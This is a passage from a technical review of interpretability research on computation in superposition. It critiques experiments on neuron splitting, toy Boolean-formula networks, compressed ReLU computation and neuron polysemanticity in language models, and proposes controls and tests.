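As the previous section showed, two neurons that each receive half the variables of a four-variable clause can detect the clause together. This contradicts the coverage argument's assumption that some neuron must receive all of a clause's variables.

A network can also score well without computing every clause exactly. In a random split, almost every clause has at least one copy that receives three of the clause's four variables. That copy can compute the AND of those three, which is wrong only when all three are on and the fourth is off. If the network used one such neuron for each of the 3.4 uncovered clauses and computed the other clauses perfectly, its accuracy on this recipe would be about 95 percent, well above the 88.7 percent that Kong and colleagues observed. The improvement therefore does not require a random split to preserve the codes.

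Splitting neurons could instead help for two simpler reasons. Each neuron now has 16 inputs rather than 32, so fewer irrelevant variables add to its sum, and the layer has twice as many thresholds to adjust. Both changes reduce interference in a broad sense, but neither depends on separating clauses.

### More neurons and more clauses

Kong and colleagues repeated the comparison with different numbers of neurons and clauses, for α = 2 and α = 4, averaging over five runs. Clause splits consistently did better than random ones, which usually did better than the dense network. With eight clauses, the improvement shrank as they added neurons. With eight neurons, it increased until there were about 16 clauses, then leveled off or declined. They conclude that splitting helps most when interference is greatest.

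That conclusion depends on the measure of improvement, which is the new accuracy divided by the old. Such a ratio has to shrink as the dense network approaches 100 percent. The previous section gave the errors of dense networks with eight clauses and a learned embedding. The next table compares the ratio with the share of those errors that a random split removes:

| Original neurons | Dense error | Random-split error | Relative gain in accuracy | Share of errors removed |
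|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 29.7% | 23.7% | 8.5% | 20% |
| 8 | 19.8% | 14.3% | 6.9% | 28% |
| 16 | 12.9% | 7.8% | 5.9% | 40% |
| 32 | 8.4% | 5.6% | 3.1% | 33% |

By the second measure, splitting helps the wider networks more, and adding clauses doesn't increase the benefit. With eight neurons, the random split removed 46 percent of the errors for 4 clauses and 32 percent for 32 clauses. So the claim that gains grow with interference is not well supported for these networks.

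The same experiments bear on whether the number of neurons or the number of weights limits a network's accuracy. Randomly splitting the neurons of an eight-neuron network raised its accuracy from 80.2 to 85.7 percent without adding weights. A dense network with 16 neurons, which has twice as many weights in the hidden layer, reached 87.1 percent. Accuracy therefore depends on how the weights are spread over neurons as well as on the number of weights.

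### Measuring the interference

Kong and colleagues measured interference using total feature capacity and the average cosine similarity between the weight vectors of different neurons. They expect the first to rise and the second to fall when features share less. All the networks below had eight neurons before splitting.

| Variables | Capacity: dense | Clause split | Random split | Cosine: dense | Clause split | Random split |
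|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 12 | 1.9 | 2.7 | 2.8 | 0.33 | 0.23 | 0.24 |
| 32 | 3.9 | 7.0 | 6.8 | 0.29 | 0.15 | 0.17 |
| 80 | 5.8 | 13.1 | 12.0 | 0.30 | 0.11 | 0.11 |
| 128 | 7.7 | 16.9 | 13.8 | 0.26 | 0.11 | 0.11 |

Both measures move in the expected direction, but splitting would change them even without further training. Splitting adds neurons, which raises the limit on total capacity that Scherlis and colleagues proved. (A total of 16.9 requires more than 16 neurons, which suggests α = 4 and a new limit of 32.) The zeros lower the cosine similarity. Two copies of the same neuron have no inputs in common, so their similarity is exactly 0. For copies of different neurons, the zeros alone reduce the expected similarity to about 1/α of its former value, a cut of at least half, while Kong and colleagues measured reductions of 27 to 64 percent.

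The measures also don't reflect the difference that matters most for accuracy. With 32 variables, the two kinds of split have almost the same capacity and similar cosines, but in the case study one network made nearly 20 times as many errors as the other.

Kong and colleagues report that both measures correlate strongly with the relative gain in accuracy as the number of neurons varies. But splitting changes the measures and the accuracy together, and the effects on both shrink in wider layers. A more informative analysis would compare random splits of the same network to see whether those with less interference are more accurate.

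Kong and colleagues also checked whether splitting makes it easier to recover the clauses by clustering the Gram matrix. In every setting they tested, clause splits scored higher than dense networks on both pairwise agreement and the adjusted Rand index. Dense networks caught up as they gained neurons. The researchers plot these scores without listing the values, and they call the evidence preliminary.

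Another measure, the *collision rate*, is the share of hidden-layer connections that help compute at least two clauses. It was calculated by tracing which connections were active for test inputs that satisfied each clause. Clause splits generally had lower collision rates, though the gap was not large in every setting.

The recovery scores have a built-in advantage, because the researchers used the clauses to decide where to put the zeros. The split always keeps variables of the same clause together and often separates variables of different clauses, so the Gram matrix reflects the clauses before training resumes. A fair baseline would be the score immediately after the split, because only an increase from there would show that the network had learned more about the clauses.

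### Image classifiers

Kong and colleagues then split networks that classify images. For FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing in ten classes, the networks received the raw pixels. For CIFAR-100 and ImageNet, which contain photographs of objects, they first used CLIP, an existing image model, to turn each picture into a list of numbers, and gave the networks only these lists.

Nobody knows the true features here, so there are no clauses to guide the split. Kong and colleagues instead trained the dense network briefly, clustered the rows of its Gram matrix, and kept the inputs of each cluster together. On ImageNet-100, a selection of 100 ImageNet classes, this *Gram split* was no better than a random one:

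| Original neurons | Dense | Gram split | Random split |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 38.5% | 59.5% | 60.3% |
| 4 | 57.0% | 71.4% | 71.5% |
| 8 | 81.6% | 84.7% | 84.7% |
| 16 | 88.6% | 89.1% | 89.2% |

Results on CIFAR-100 showed the same pattern, with large gains in very narrow layers and almost none beyond 64 neurons. The accuracy of a five-layer network on all 1,000 ImageNet classes improved only slightly, from 13.0 to 13.9 percent with 6 neurons per layer and from 46.9 to 47.0 percent with 16.

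Kong and colleagues suggest that the clustering probably did not recover the true features. That is plausible, but it also means that the image experiments lack a split known to match the features, which was the comparison that made the Boolean case informative. Without it, these results don't show that the gains came from separating features.

Grouping did matter in one setting, where a convolutional network was trained on CIFAR-100 images together with the classifier and passed it a list of 512 numbers. A Gram split of eight neurons reached 42.3 percent accuracy, compared with 14.9 percent for a random split. The dense network was at 1.0 percent, the level of random guessing among 100 classes. It is unclear why its Gram matrix helped, since a network that has learned so little is unlikely to provide information about features.

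The number of classes also affected the gain. With ten neurons on CIFAR-100, a random split added 0.8 points when the task had 40 classes and 5.9 points when it had 100. This fits an explanation based on interference, since more classes mean more features to distinguish. But a network with ten neurons also has to compute all 100 class scores from ten numbers, and splitting the neurons provides more numbers. This could help even if the features never collided in the first layer. The Boolean networks don't have this bottleneck because they have a single output.

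### Controls and other explanations

Kong and colleagues think splitting works by reducing collisions. Because random splits achieve much of the gain, they conclude that assigning features precisely to neurons is not the main reason it works. They used two controls on CIFAR-100 to rule out simpler explanations.

In the first control, each copy has as many non-zero weights as in a normal split, but the researchers choose each copy's inputs independently. Two copies can then share an input, and some inputs may reach neither copy. In the second control, a version of DropConnect, they switch off a new random set of weights at every training step and use all the weights, scaled down, at test time.

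| Original neurons | Dense | Disjoint random split | Overlap allowed | DropConnect |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 32.7% | 50.9% | 51.0% | 32.2% |
| 8 | 57.8% | 65.8% | 64.8% | 54.9% |
| 16 | 69.7% | 72.8% | 71.8% | 68.0% |
| 32 | 76.4% | 77.1% | 76.0% | 75.1% |
| 128 | 79.2% | 79.4% | 79.1% | 78.9% |

DropConnect is worse than the dense network at every width, so the benefit does not come from randomly dropping weights during training. The paper concludes from the other control, in which the copies' inputs can overlap, that disjoint inputs matter, rather than width alone. The results support this less well. With four neurons the overlapping version captures the whole gain, and with eight neurons it captures 7 of the 8 points. Disjoint inputs make a clear difference only from about 16 neurons, where the gains are already small. Even that difference is ambiguous. Because the number of weights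 is fixed, each input connected to both copies leaves another connected to neither, so the control loses information as well as adding collisions.

The most obvious alternative explanation is that wide, sparse layers work better in general. Golubeva, Neyshabur and Gur-Ari (2020), in *Are wider nets better given the same number of parameters?*, trained such networks from scratch, with randomly chosen weights fixed at zero. Making an image classifier with 11.7 million weights almost three times as wide, without adding weights, raised its accuracy on ImageNet from 68.0 to 70.7 percent. An equally wide dense network, with 90.7 million weights, reached 70.9 percent.

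Golubeva and colleagues explain this without referring to features. They compare how similar the hidden layer's outputs are for two inputs before training with how similar they would be in an infinitely wide layer. In a small network, the width at which these similarities matched best was also roughly the width with the best accuracy. They hypothesize that this match explains the benefit, which does not rule out interference as a cause. But they also found a benefit in networks without ReLUs, where splitting a neuron does not by itself change what the layer computes. Interference between ANDs cannot explain that result. The output bottleneck might, because the narrowest of those networks had five hidden neurons for ten classes.

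Another possibility is that splitting makes the task easier to learn. The dense Boolean network had enough neurons for a perfect solution, but training failed to find it, which supports this explanation. Kong and colleagues also found on CIFAR-100 that splitting earlier in training gave higher final accuracy, and they suggest that a late split can leave the network stuck in a poor arrangement. This explanation is compatible with theirs if the difficulty comes from clauses pulling the same neuron in different directions. A researcher could test how much the extra neurons contribute by keeping the original eight and restricting each to half the clauses. If that network also became nearly perfect, the well-placed zeros would explain the gain without the extra neurons.

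Research on language models gives some support to the link between width, sparsity and less sharing. *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits* (2025) reports that a larger model was more capable and easier to interpret than a smaller one with the same number of non-zero weights. This design resembles that of Kong and colleagues because the larger model has fewer non-zero weights per neuron.

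However, less sharing does not always improve performance. In *Sparse Transformer*, Korznikov, Dontsov and Tutubalina (2026) trained small language models in which only a few neurons per layer can be active at once. They measured how well a description of each neuron predicts when it is active, where 0.5 is chance. The sparse model scored 0.866 and a dense model of the same width scored 0.667, so width alone did not account for the clearer neurons. But the sparse model predicted text only about as well as a dense model with an eighth as many neurons per layer.

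## Checking whether a network computes more functions than it has neurons

Neurons in the networks described so far often help compute several clauses, but computation in superposition also requires the network to compute more features than it has neurons. Even a network designed to meet this condition can fail to meet it.

### Why the formula networks are a doubtful case

Adler and colleagues trained some networks with 64 clauses and only 16 hidden neurons. But errors begin at about one clause per neuron, so a network with many more clauses than neurons no longer evaluates the formula reliably. Adler and colleagues say that they do not really achieve superposition in these experiments. They found a similar limit for networks with two outputs, which trained fairly well as long as the total number of clauses did not exceed the number of hidden neurons.

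They also report that networks can handle many more clauses if each has only two variables. But such a network may have to compute far fewer functions than there are clauses. For example, the OR of all 120 pairs of 16 variables is true exactly when at least two variables are on, so one neuron with weights of 1 and a bias of −1 computes it. One neuron can also cover all the pairs that contain a given variable, by the same method as for (x1 AND x2) OR (x1 AND x3) in an earlier section. With 32 variables, every pair contains at least one of the first 31, so 31 such neurons can compute any OR of pairs, even one with all 496. This is not superposition, because each neuron computes a single feature.

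A network with a single True/False output doesn't have to keep the values of the clauses separate, so a better test gives every function its own output. If there are more functions than neurons, and no function is a weighted sum of the others, the network cannot get all of them exactly right. We can then check whether its errors are smaller than a network could achieve without sharing neurons between functions.

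### An advantage that came from the labels

Braun, Bushnaq and colleagues (2025) set up a test of this kind in *Interpretability in Parameter Space* to evaluate methods that split a network's weights into parts with separate functions. Their network receives 100 numbers, most of them zero and the rest between −1 and 1, and has to compute the ReLU of each with only 50 hidden neurons. This task is known as *compressed computation*.

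A network that doesn't share neurons between ReLUs could use one neuron for each of 50 ReLUs and ignore the other 50. When the input of an ignored ReLU is not zero, the average squared error is 1/6, because the input is positive half the time and the average square of a positive input is 1/3. Averaged over all 100 ReLUs, the error is 1/12, or about 0.083. The trained network had a lower error than this on sparse inputs, so it seemed to compute more than 50 ReLUs.

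Bhagat, Molas-Medina and colleagues (2026), in *Compressed Computation is (probably) not Computation in Superposition*, traced the advantage to the network's *residual connection*, which adds a layer's input to its output. The network works in four steps:

1. A fixed random embedding C0 turns the 100 inputs into 1,000 coordinates.
2. The hidden layer reads these coordinates and computes a change to them.
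3. The residual connection adds the original coordinates, C0x, to that change.
4. The transposed embedding C0ᵀ turns the sum into 100 outputs.

The correct output is x + ReLU(x). The residual connection is supposed to supply x, leaving the ReLUs to the hidden layer, but it actually supplies C0ᵀC0x. Because the embedding's directions are only almost at right angles, C0ᵀC0 has small random numbers off its diagonal, typically about 0.03 in size. The hidden layer has to correct for them, so its real target is

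ReLU(x) + Mx, where M = I − C0ᵀC0 and I is the identity matrix

The matrix M mixes a little of every other input into each output. A network with two inputs and one neuron shows how this can lower the error without making the network better at approximating the ReLUs. Suppose only one input is on at a time, with a value of 1 or −1, and the targets are ReLU(x1) + m·x2 and ReLU(x2) + m·x1. The neuron can compute ReLU(x1) and ignore x2, or compute ReLU(x1 + x2), which is used for both outputs. The table gives the total squared error of the two outputs, averaged over the four possible inputs, with the best output weights.

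| m | Neuron for x1 only | Shared neuron |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
| 0.1 | 0.26 | 0.21 |
| 0.3 | 0.32 | 0.17 |
| 0.6 | 0.52 | 0.22 |

Without mixing, sharing the neuron has no benefit. The shared neuron always sends the same signal to both outputs, and mixing makes part of the unwanted signal correct. The shared neuron does not compute the ReLUs themselves any more accurately, since its error against the plain ReLUs is still 0.25 when m = 0.1.

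Bhagat and colleagues found the same pattern at full size by training a simpler, equivalent network directly on ReLU(x) + Mx. With M set to zero, the network did not beat the baseline on sparse inputs. With a random M, the loss fell as the entries grew to a typical size of about 0.03, then rose again. They also continued training a network without mixing after first training it with mixing. The loss immediately returned to the baseline, so the mixing had not merely helped training find a good solution for the ReLUs.

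The mechanism is only partly clear. The neurons mostly read and write along about 50 directions determined by M. Bhagat and colleagues constructed weights from M alone, which beat the baseline for a range of mixing strengths but did not match the trained network. Shi and colleagues cite this case as a reason not to treat a lower loss alone as proof of computation in superposition.

### Changing the loss

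Heimersheim, who took part in that study, returned to the problem with Ferreira da Silva in *Compressed Computation under L⁴ Loss is likely Computation in Superposition* (July 2026). They removed the residual connection, which also removed the mixing term. When they trained the network on the usual squared error, it computed half of the ReLUs almost perfectly and did not compute the rest. When they trained it on the fourth power of the error instead, it learned all 100 about equally well.

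They measured how evenly the error was spread across the 100 features with the *coefficient of variation*, the standard deviation of the features' errors divided by their mean. It is 1 when half the features have no error and the others all have the same error. It was 0.999 for the network trained on squared error and 0.03 for the one trained on the fourth power of the error.

An even spread is weak evidence by itself, because a network that always outputs zero has one too. Bhagat and colleagues also saw similar responses to all the inputs in the network with the mixing term. The size of the error is stronger evidence. A network that computes 50 ReLUs and ignores the others has a fourth-power loss 28 times that of the trained network. Adding a constant to the ignored outputs gives a better baseline, but its loss is still 26 times that of the trained network.

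The two-input example also shows why the exponent in the loss matters. Without mixing, the neuron for x1 alone makes an error of 1 on one of the four inputs. The shared neuron makes two errors of ½ on each of two inputs. If the loss raises errors to the power q, the average loss is 1/4 for the first neuron and (1/2)^q for the shared one. The two are equal at q = 2, and at q = 4 the shared neuron's loss is only a quarter as high. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim tried exponents of 2.5, 3, 4, 6 and 8, and all produced an even spread.

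In the full network, sharing increases the squared error. When one input is on, the output that should respond is slightly too small, and many other outputs show small false signals. The next table uses round numbers for an input of 1, and the false signal of 0.08 is a rough estimate.

| Network | Right output | Each of the other 99 | Squared error | Fourth-power error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Always outputs zero | 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
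| Computes 50 ReLUs, ignores 50 | 1 or 0 | 0 | 0.5 on average | 0.5 on average |
| Shares neurons | 0.8 | 0.08 | 0.67 | 0.006 |

Borobia and colleagues retrained both kinds of network and confirmed the difference in squared error, which was 0.00119 after training on the fourth power and 0.00083 after training on the square. Each input was on 1 percent of the time, so the baseline of 0.083 predicts the second figure. Training on squared error therefore does not favor the shared solution that training on the fourth power produces.

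So whether the network "computes 100 functions" depends on how one counts errors. If a later layer depends only on which inputs are on, many small errors do less harm than a few large ones, because a threshold can remove the small ones. Borobia and colleagues gave the networks inputs of zeros and ones and applied a threshold to the outputs. The network trained on squared error identified a single active input only 49 percent of the time, while the one trained on the fourth power of the error was always right with three inputs on.

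However, that threshold test mainly measures storage, because the ReLU leaves zeros and ones unchanged. With four inputs on, a linear readout of the same code, followed by a threshold, was right 98.5 percent of the time, compared with 84.4 percent for the network. The task requires computation only when some inputs are negative, because the network has to turn those into zeros.

### Codes for single inputs

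Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim found that each input has weights of about 0.34 on five to seven neurons and about −0.02 on the others. Those five to seven neurons are the input's code, and each neuron belongs to 10 to 12 codes. If the codes were random, two of them would share only about 0.6 neurons on average.

When one input is 1 and the others are zero, each neuron in that input's code outputs about 0.34 and the rest output zero. When the input is −1, the neurons in its code output zero and the rest output only about 0.02. Every neuron in the code therefore computes the ReLU of that input, just as every neuron in a clause's code computes the clause's AND. The output weights are close to a scaled *pseudoinverse* (an approximate inverse) of the input weights.

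To test whether the codes identify the inputs, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim took the neuron outputs produced by one input and placed them on the code of another, for every pair of inputs with codes of equal length. The new code's output was the largest in every case, so the result depends on which neurons are used rather than on their exact values. The test covers all 100 inputs, including those that a network without sharing would ignore. But it checks only the readout, with one input on at a time, so it provides little evidence about interference between active inputs.

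They then rebuilt the network from its list of codes and three numbers: one weight for neurons in the code, one for the others, and a scale for the pseudoinverse. Its loss was 1.13 times that of the trained network. The three numbers alone do not specify the network, because the list of codes contains 5,000 yes/no entries. To find out whether those particular codes matter, Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim replaced them with artificial ones of five neurons each:

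| Codes | Loss relative to the trained network |
|---|---|
| From the trained network | 1.13 |
| Random | 1.90 |
| Random, with overlaps reduced | 1.36 |
| Equal use of every neuron | 1.67 |
| Equal use of every neuron, with overlaps reduced | 1.12 |

Codes with small overlaps work better, but it makes little difference which of them is used. Even the unadjusted random codes are far better than the baseline without sharing. The trained network therefore looks much like the random sparse codes that Hänni and colleagues proposed in theory, although their proofs concern ANDs rather than ReLUs.

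Most of the remaining gap comes from differences between individual weights. Neurons that belong to more codes tend to have smaller weights, which explains about two thirds of the variation. But the weights vary about as much when every neuron belongs to the same number of codes, so compensating for unequal numbers of codes cannot be the whole reason. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim also trained a network ten times as large, with 1,000 ReLUs and 500 neurons. They found that its errors were again evenly spread, with a coefficient of variation of 0.06, but did not check it for codes.

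### A network that resembles a Bloom filter

Gibson (2026) trained a network to identify which of its inputs are on, where the correct output for an active input is the same regardless of the input's size. Gibson concluded that the network learns something close to a *Bloom filter*, which *Streaming Encoding Algorithms for Scalable Hyperdimensional Computing* (2022) describes as a standard approximate data structure for representing sets. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim describe Gibson's work as similar to theirs.

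A Bloom filter is a row of bits that all start at 0. Each possible item has a few assigned positions in the row, and adding an item sets those positions to 1. To check whether the set contains an item, one looks at whether all its positions are 1. Suppose that a filter has nine bits and four possible items, and that the set contains A and B:

| Item | Positions | Bits that are 1 | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|
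| A | 1, 4, 7 | All three | In the set |
| B | 2, 4, 9 | All three | In the set |
| C | 1, 2, 9 | All three | In the set (wrong) |
| D | 3, 4, 7 | Two of three | Not in the set |

The filter never misses an item that is in the set, but it can wrongly report one that is not, such as C. Such errors are rare if the row is long enough. With 100 positions, five random positions per item and five items in the set, about 23 percent of the bits are 1, and the chance that another item's five bits are all 1 is about 0.06 percent.

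A network can use each item's three positions as its code. Active inputs add up at each position, so position 4 receives a signal from both A and B, but a Bloom filter needs a 1 there. If every active input contributes at least 1, the formula used earlier to compute an OR, ReLU(s) − ReLU(s − 1), clips the sum s at each position to 0 or 1. The output for an item then adds up the values at its three positions and checks whether the total exceeds 2.5.

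This clipping removes one kind of interference. In the hand-built network for three clauses, a shared neuron that received signals from both clauses output 2, which raised the readout of the false clause. After clipping, an active input can contribute at most 1 at any position, so a false alarm requires the active inputs to cover every position of the wrong item.

Clipping suits Gibson's task because the size of the input does not affect the answer. It would not work for the ReLU task, where an input of 0.3 must produce 0.3 and an input of 0.9 must produce 0.9. But both networks learned codes in which each weight is either clearly on or clearly off. According to Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim, nearly the same details remain unexplained in both, including why the weights within the codes vary in size.

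### A dense circuit for all pairs

The all-pairs task that Newgas studied, which Hänni and colleagues call *Universal-AND*, has a separate readout for each AND. It has 4,950 ANDs, and Newgas usually used 1,000 neurons, so there were nearly five ANDs per neuron. Training produced the dense weights described earlier instead of sparse codes.

A similar pattern of readout weights appeared when Newgas froze the first layer at random values and trained only the readout. The learned first layer, with its two weight values per neuron, improved the loss only by a constant factor. Newgas therefore offers another interpretation of the result, that a linear readout can approximate any Boolean function of sparse inputs if the network stores them in random enough directions. However, the published pattern for the frozen layer comes from a network with 10,000 neurons, which is more than the number of ANDs.

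A network can thus compute more functions than it has neurons even if training contributes little to the hidden layer. The readout does much of the computation, with 1,000 weights for each AND in this task. Newgas limits only the number of neurons and says that the networks are far from the theoretical limits on parameters.

### What favors sparse codes or dense circuits

To compute the ReLU of one input, a neuron needs only that input, and any other active input disturbs it. Sparse codes limit this interference by sending inputs to mostly different neurons. To compute an AND, a neuron has to receive both inputs. In the earlier example of a sparse layer with 1,000 neurons, only about ten receive both inputs of a given pair, whereas in a dense layer all 1,000 do. Each neuron in the dense layer is noisier, but the readout can average over many more of them. A formula with a few chosen clauses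 falls between these two tasks, because only some pairs of inputs have to reach the same neuron.

The number of active inputs, s, also matters. In Newgas's approximate analysis, the variance grows as s² for the dense circuit but only as s for the sparse one. In the experiments, the dense circuit worked with three active inputs. From about ten, some networks, especially those with narrow layers, added the two inputs of each pair and multiplied the sum by about 0.4 instead of computing AND.

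The analysis is less decisive at the size of the experiments than it appears, because its formula for the sparse design describes much wider layers. That design connects each input to a fraction log²m/√n of the neurons, where m is the number of inputs and n the number of neurons. For 100 inputs and 1,000 neurons, this is 67 percent with natural logarithms, so the "sparse" design would be almost as dense as the learned circuit.

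The training methods also differ. Newgas used *weight decay*, which penalizes the squares of the weights and so favors spreading a signal over many of them. A single weight of 1 has a penalty of 1, while 100 weights of 0.01, which add up to the same total, have a combined penalty of only 0.01. Newgas also weighted the examples so that pairs with no, one or two active inputs counted equally. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim instead used the fourth power of the error, which penalizes the largest overlaps most. Training the all-pairs task on the fourth power, with and without weight decay, would help show whether the task or the training method determines the kind of circuit the network learns.

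### Tests for computation in superposition

- Give every function its own output, and work out exactly what the hidden layer has to produce. If the network has a residual connection, include whatever that connection adds or leaves out. For a Boolean formula, use one output per clause, because the OR alone can be much easier to compute than the clauses.
- Compare the loss with that of the best network without sharing. This baseline should spend each neuron on one function and use the best constant for the functions it ignores. Report the comparison in squared error as well as in the loss used for training, since the two can favor different solutions.
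- Measure the error of each feature separately, and include the false signals that appear when the feature is off. Ferreira da Silva and Heimersheim plotted the errors only for positive inputs, which leaves out most of the squared error in the round-number example above.
- Swap codes between features, and repeat the test with several inputs on. The swapped feature should still be recognizable, and the false signals should be largest for features whose codes overlap most with the active ones.
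- Run the frozen-first-layer control described earlier for networks trained on formulas, with both dense random weights and random sparse codes. If the frozen network does as well as the trained one, the layer may still compute more functions than it has neurons, but training its weights has added nothing measurable.

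## What the toy results say about real networks

Adler and colleagues suggest that soft Boolean formulas underlie many of the more complex computations in neural networks, and possibly computation in the brain, though they call this idea speculative. Their evidence comes from small networks, most with one hidden layer. The inputs to these networks differ from text and images in several ways, some of which change what a researcher should expect to find in the weights of a real network.

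### A known list of on/off features

In a toy task, the formula gives a complete list of features. A large network may have no single correct list, because the list depends on the level of detail. Greenspan, Berman and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Worst-Case Guarantees with Scale-Aware Interpretability*, point out that larger sparse autoencoders often split coarse features into finer ones, so a "scientist" feature can become separate features for Einstein, Turing and Goeppert-Mayer. Formulas have the same ambiguity when clauses share variables, since a neuron that computes x1 AND (x2 OR x3) can be described as handling one feature or two clauses. Read-once formulas don't have this ambiguity, so success on them doesn't show that a method can handle it.

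The level of detail also affects which neurons count as polysemantic. Adler and colleagues call a neuron in the image model CLIP polysemantic because it responds both to pictures of spiders and to text about Spider-Man, but other researchers might treat these as a single topic.

Features in real networks may also vary in strength instead of being on or off, which makes ANDs less reliable. The neuron ReLU(x1 + x2 − 1) outputs 1 when both inputs are 1, but also when x1 is 2 and x2 is 0, so one strong feature can produce the same output as two moderate ones. Kong and colleagues' recipe avoids this by keeping every "on" value between 3 and 3.5.

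Even describing a feature by its strength may be too simple. In *Do Not Rely on the Linear Representation Hypothesis*, Hewitt (2026) trained a single vector that steered a language model toward one of four tasks, depending on how strongly the vector was applied. Hewitt also trained two vectors that each steered the model toward one task, but steered it toward an unrelated task when added together. Hewitt deliberately searched for these vectors, so they show how a model can respond to an artificial direction, but not necessarily how it represents features in ordinary text.

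### Correlated features

*From Data Statistics to Feature Geometry* (Prieto, Stevinson and colleagues, 2026) shows that overlap between features can help when the features tend to occur together. Most toy models treat overlap as a source of noise.

Suppose a network stores the words "Christmas" and "December" in one number. It adds 0.71 for each word present and reads each word back by multiplying the total by 0.71.

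| Words present | Stored number | Readout for each word |
|---|---|---|
| Neither | 0 | 0 |
| One | 0.71 | 0.5 |
| Both | 1.41 | 1 |

If the two words always occur together, both readouts are correct, and half of each word's signal comes from the other word. The same overlap causes errors if the words occur independently.

Prieto and colleagues tested this on WikiText-103, a collection of Wikipedia text. They took the 10,000 most frequent words, leaving out very common ones such as prepositions, and recorded which of them occurred in each block of 20 lines or paragraphs. They then trained networks to compress these lists and reconstruct them through a ReLU. When the network compressed each list to only 200 numbers, words with related meanings, such as sports terms or proper names, formed clusters. The clusters were weaker with 800 numbers but returned when the researchers added weight decay.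 With 1,000 numbers, the twelve months formed a circle in calendar order, as researchers have also seen in language models.

Weight decay penalizes squared weights, so it favors a network that relies on correlations over one that keeps its features separate and uses the ReLU to remove interference. Keeping features separate requires a direction of length about 1 for each feature, so for 10,000 words the squared weights add up to about 10,000. A network that relies on correlations needs a total of only about 200 if it stores 200 numbers.

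The inputs in the formula experiments are correlated too. In the random-clause recipe with eight separate clauses of four variables, two variables from the same clause are on together in about 10 percent of inputs, compared with about 1 percent for two variables from different clauses. Prieto and colleagues' networks learned without labels and still grouped words that occur together. Some of the similarity between the weights of a clause's variables could therefore come from these correlations rather than from learning the AND.

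This explanation is probably incomplete, because Bronstein and colleagues found neurons aligned with the clauses even when all the variables were independent. A direct control would be to train an autoencoder on the same inputs without labels and count how often the variables of a clause get matching signs.

Correlations between whole clauses could also change which ones share neurons. In the hand-built network with three clauses, the neuron shared by (x2 AND x4) and (x7 AND x9) caused false alarms. If those two clauses were nearly always true together, the neuron's signal would usually be correct. We might therefore expect neurons in a real network to be shared mainly by features that occur together, but a random formula has no such groups of clauses.

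### Unequal importance and mixed clause lengths

The clauses in the published recipes are about equally common, but Elhage and colleagues expected features in real networks to be less uniform. In their toy models, differences in the features' importance or sparsity gradually distorted their arrangement until it abruptly changed to a different one.

Unequal frequencies would also change the capacity measurements. Suppose a network computes only the 32 most common of 64 clauses and answers False for the rest. It gets 25 percent of a balanced test set wrong if all the clauses are equally common, but only about 7 percent if each clause's frequency is inversely proportional to its rank, as word frequencies roughly are. The breakdown at about one clause per neuron might therefore be much less abrupt on realistic data.

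Each recipe also gives all its clauses the same length, but a real network is unlikely to combine the same number of features every time. Mixed lengths make it harder for clauses to share a neuron. Suppose a neuron has a bias of −1 and weights of 1 on x1 and x2, so that it computes x1 AND x2, and it must also detect the clause x3 AND x4 AND x5 AND x6. If the weights on these four variables were also 1, any two of them would switch the neuron on. Weights of ⅓ prevent this, since three of the four variables only bring the sum up to the threshold and all four exceed it. But the neuron then outputs 1 for the short clause and only ⅓ for the long one. The weights have the same sign for both clauses, so a researcher who looked only at signs would miss this difference.

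### Layers, gates and signs

Adler and colleagues outline a way to decode a language model's layers one by one, but they have no algorithm for a crucial step. In *Returning to the Neuron Basis for Interpretability, Part 1*, Shone and Dunlap (2026) moved neurons' outputs to other layers and found that an output keeps roughly the same meaning across most of the model. Part of the problem may therefore be easier than it looks, because one list of directions might work for many layers. That would limit the build-up of errors from one layer to the next.

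The neurons themselves also differ. Tigges, Kowal and colleagues (2026), in *Neurons as an Interpretable Basis*, studied a model from the Qwen family whose neurons have a *gate*. Each neuron computes two weighted sums of its inputs, passes the first through a smooth relative of the ReLU called SiLU, and multiplies the result by the second. Such a neuron can compute an AND without matching weights. In this example, the first sum has a weight of 1 on x1 only, and the second has a weight of 1 on x2 only:

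| x1 | x2 | SiLU of the first sum | Second sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 0 | 0.73 | 0 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 0.73 | 1 | 0.73 |

The neuron is on only when both inputs are on, and it needs no bias. But x1 and x2 don't have similar columns in either weight matrix, so a search for matching columns would miss this AND.

Gates also affect the distinction between positive and negative witnesses, which relies on ReLU neurons never having negative outputs. A gated neuron can have a negative output, so the same neuron can push in either direction.

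The signs of the input weights can mislead as well. The one-layer language model that Turner and colleagues studied has a feature that is strongly active on line breaks and weakly active on some other whitespace. Judging by the weights, it seems to detect something else:

- Its largest positive weights come from positions in the text. Positions also affect the feature through the attention layer, and the two effects add up to a roughly constant value.
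- The line-break token has only a weak positive weight.
- The strongest negative weights among the tokens belong to whitespace, even though some whitespace activates the feature.

Someone who sorted these weights by sign and size would get the feature wrong. This kind of cancellation can't happen in a formula network with one hidden layer, because each input has only one path to each neuron. Turner and colleagues found which weights mattered by measuring their effects on about 537 million tokens of text, information that a method using only the weights doesn't have.

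### Neurons with one main job

In the 16-neuron network for eight pairs, neuron 4 helps compute four unrelated clauses. Several studies from autumn 2026 suggest that such neurons are uncommon in language models.

From preliminary audits of Qwen3-32B, an open language model, Cammarata estimates that about 90 percent of "neuron poles" have one main job, often with small related offshoots. (A pole is the positive or negative side of a neuron's activity.) Another 7 percent have two related jobs, and 2 to 4 percent are not yet understood. Cammarata says the figures depend on how much weak activity one includes and on what counts as one thing. For example, a neuron for the Titanic also responds weakly to other voyages and to steam engines.

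Cammarata's explanation is that neurons expand to detect related patterns during training. One neuron first detected the letters "iy", then "diy", and finally "do it yourself", which doesn't contain "iy".

Tigges and colleagues reached a similar conclusion by tracing which earlier neurons activate a neuron and how later ones use its output. Most neurons had a single role or one that far outweighed the others, though some were genuinely polysemantic.

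These results are evidence against the idea that language models assign unrelated features to neurons as freely as the formula networks do. But the clauses of a random formula are all unrelated, so any that shared a neuron in the formula networks had to be unrelated. A better comparison would use a formula with families of clauses that have variables in common and tend to be true together. With 16 clauses in four equal families, two clauses picked at random would belong to the same family 20 percent of the time. If clauses that share a neuron came from the same family much more often than that, the toy networks would show the tendency that Cammarata describes.

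### What a neuron adds to the output

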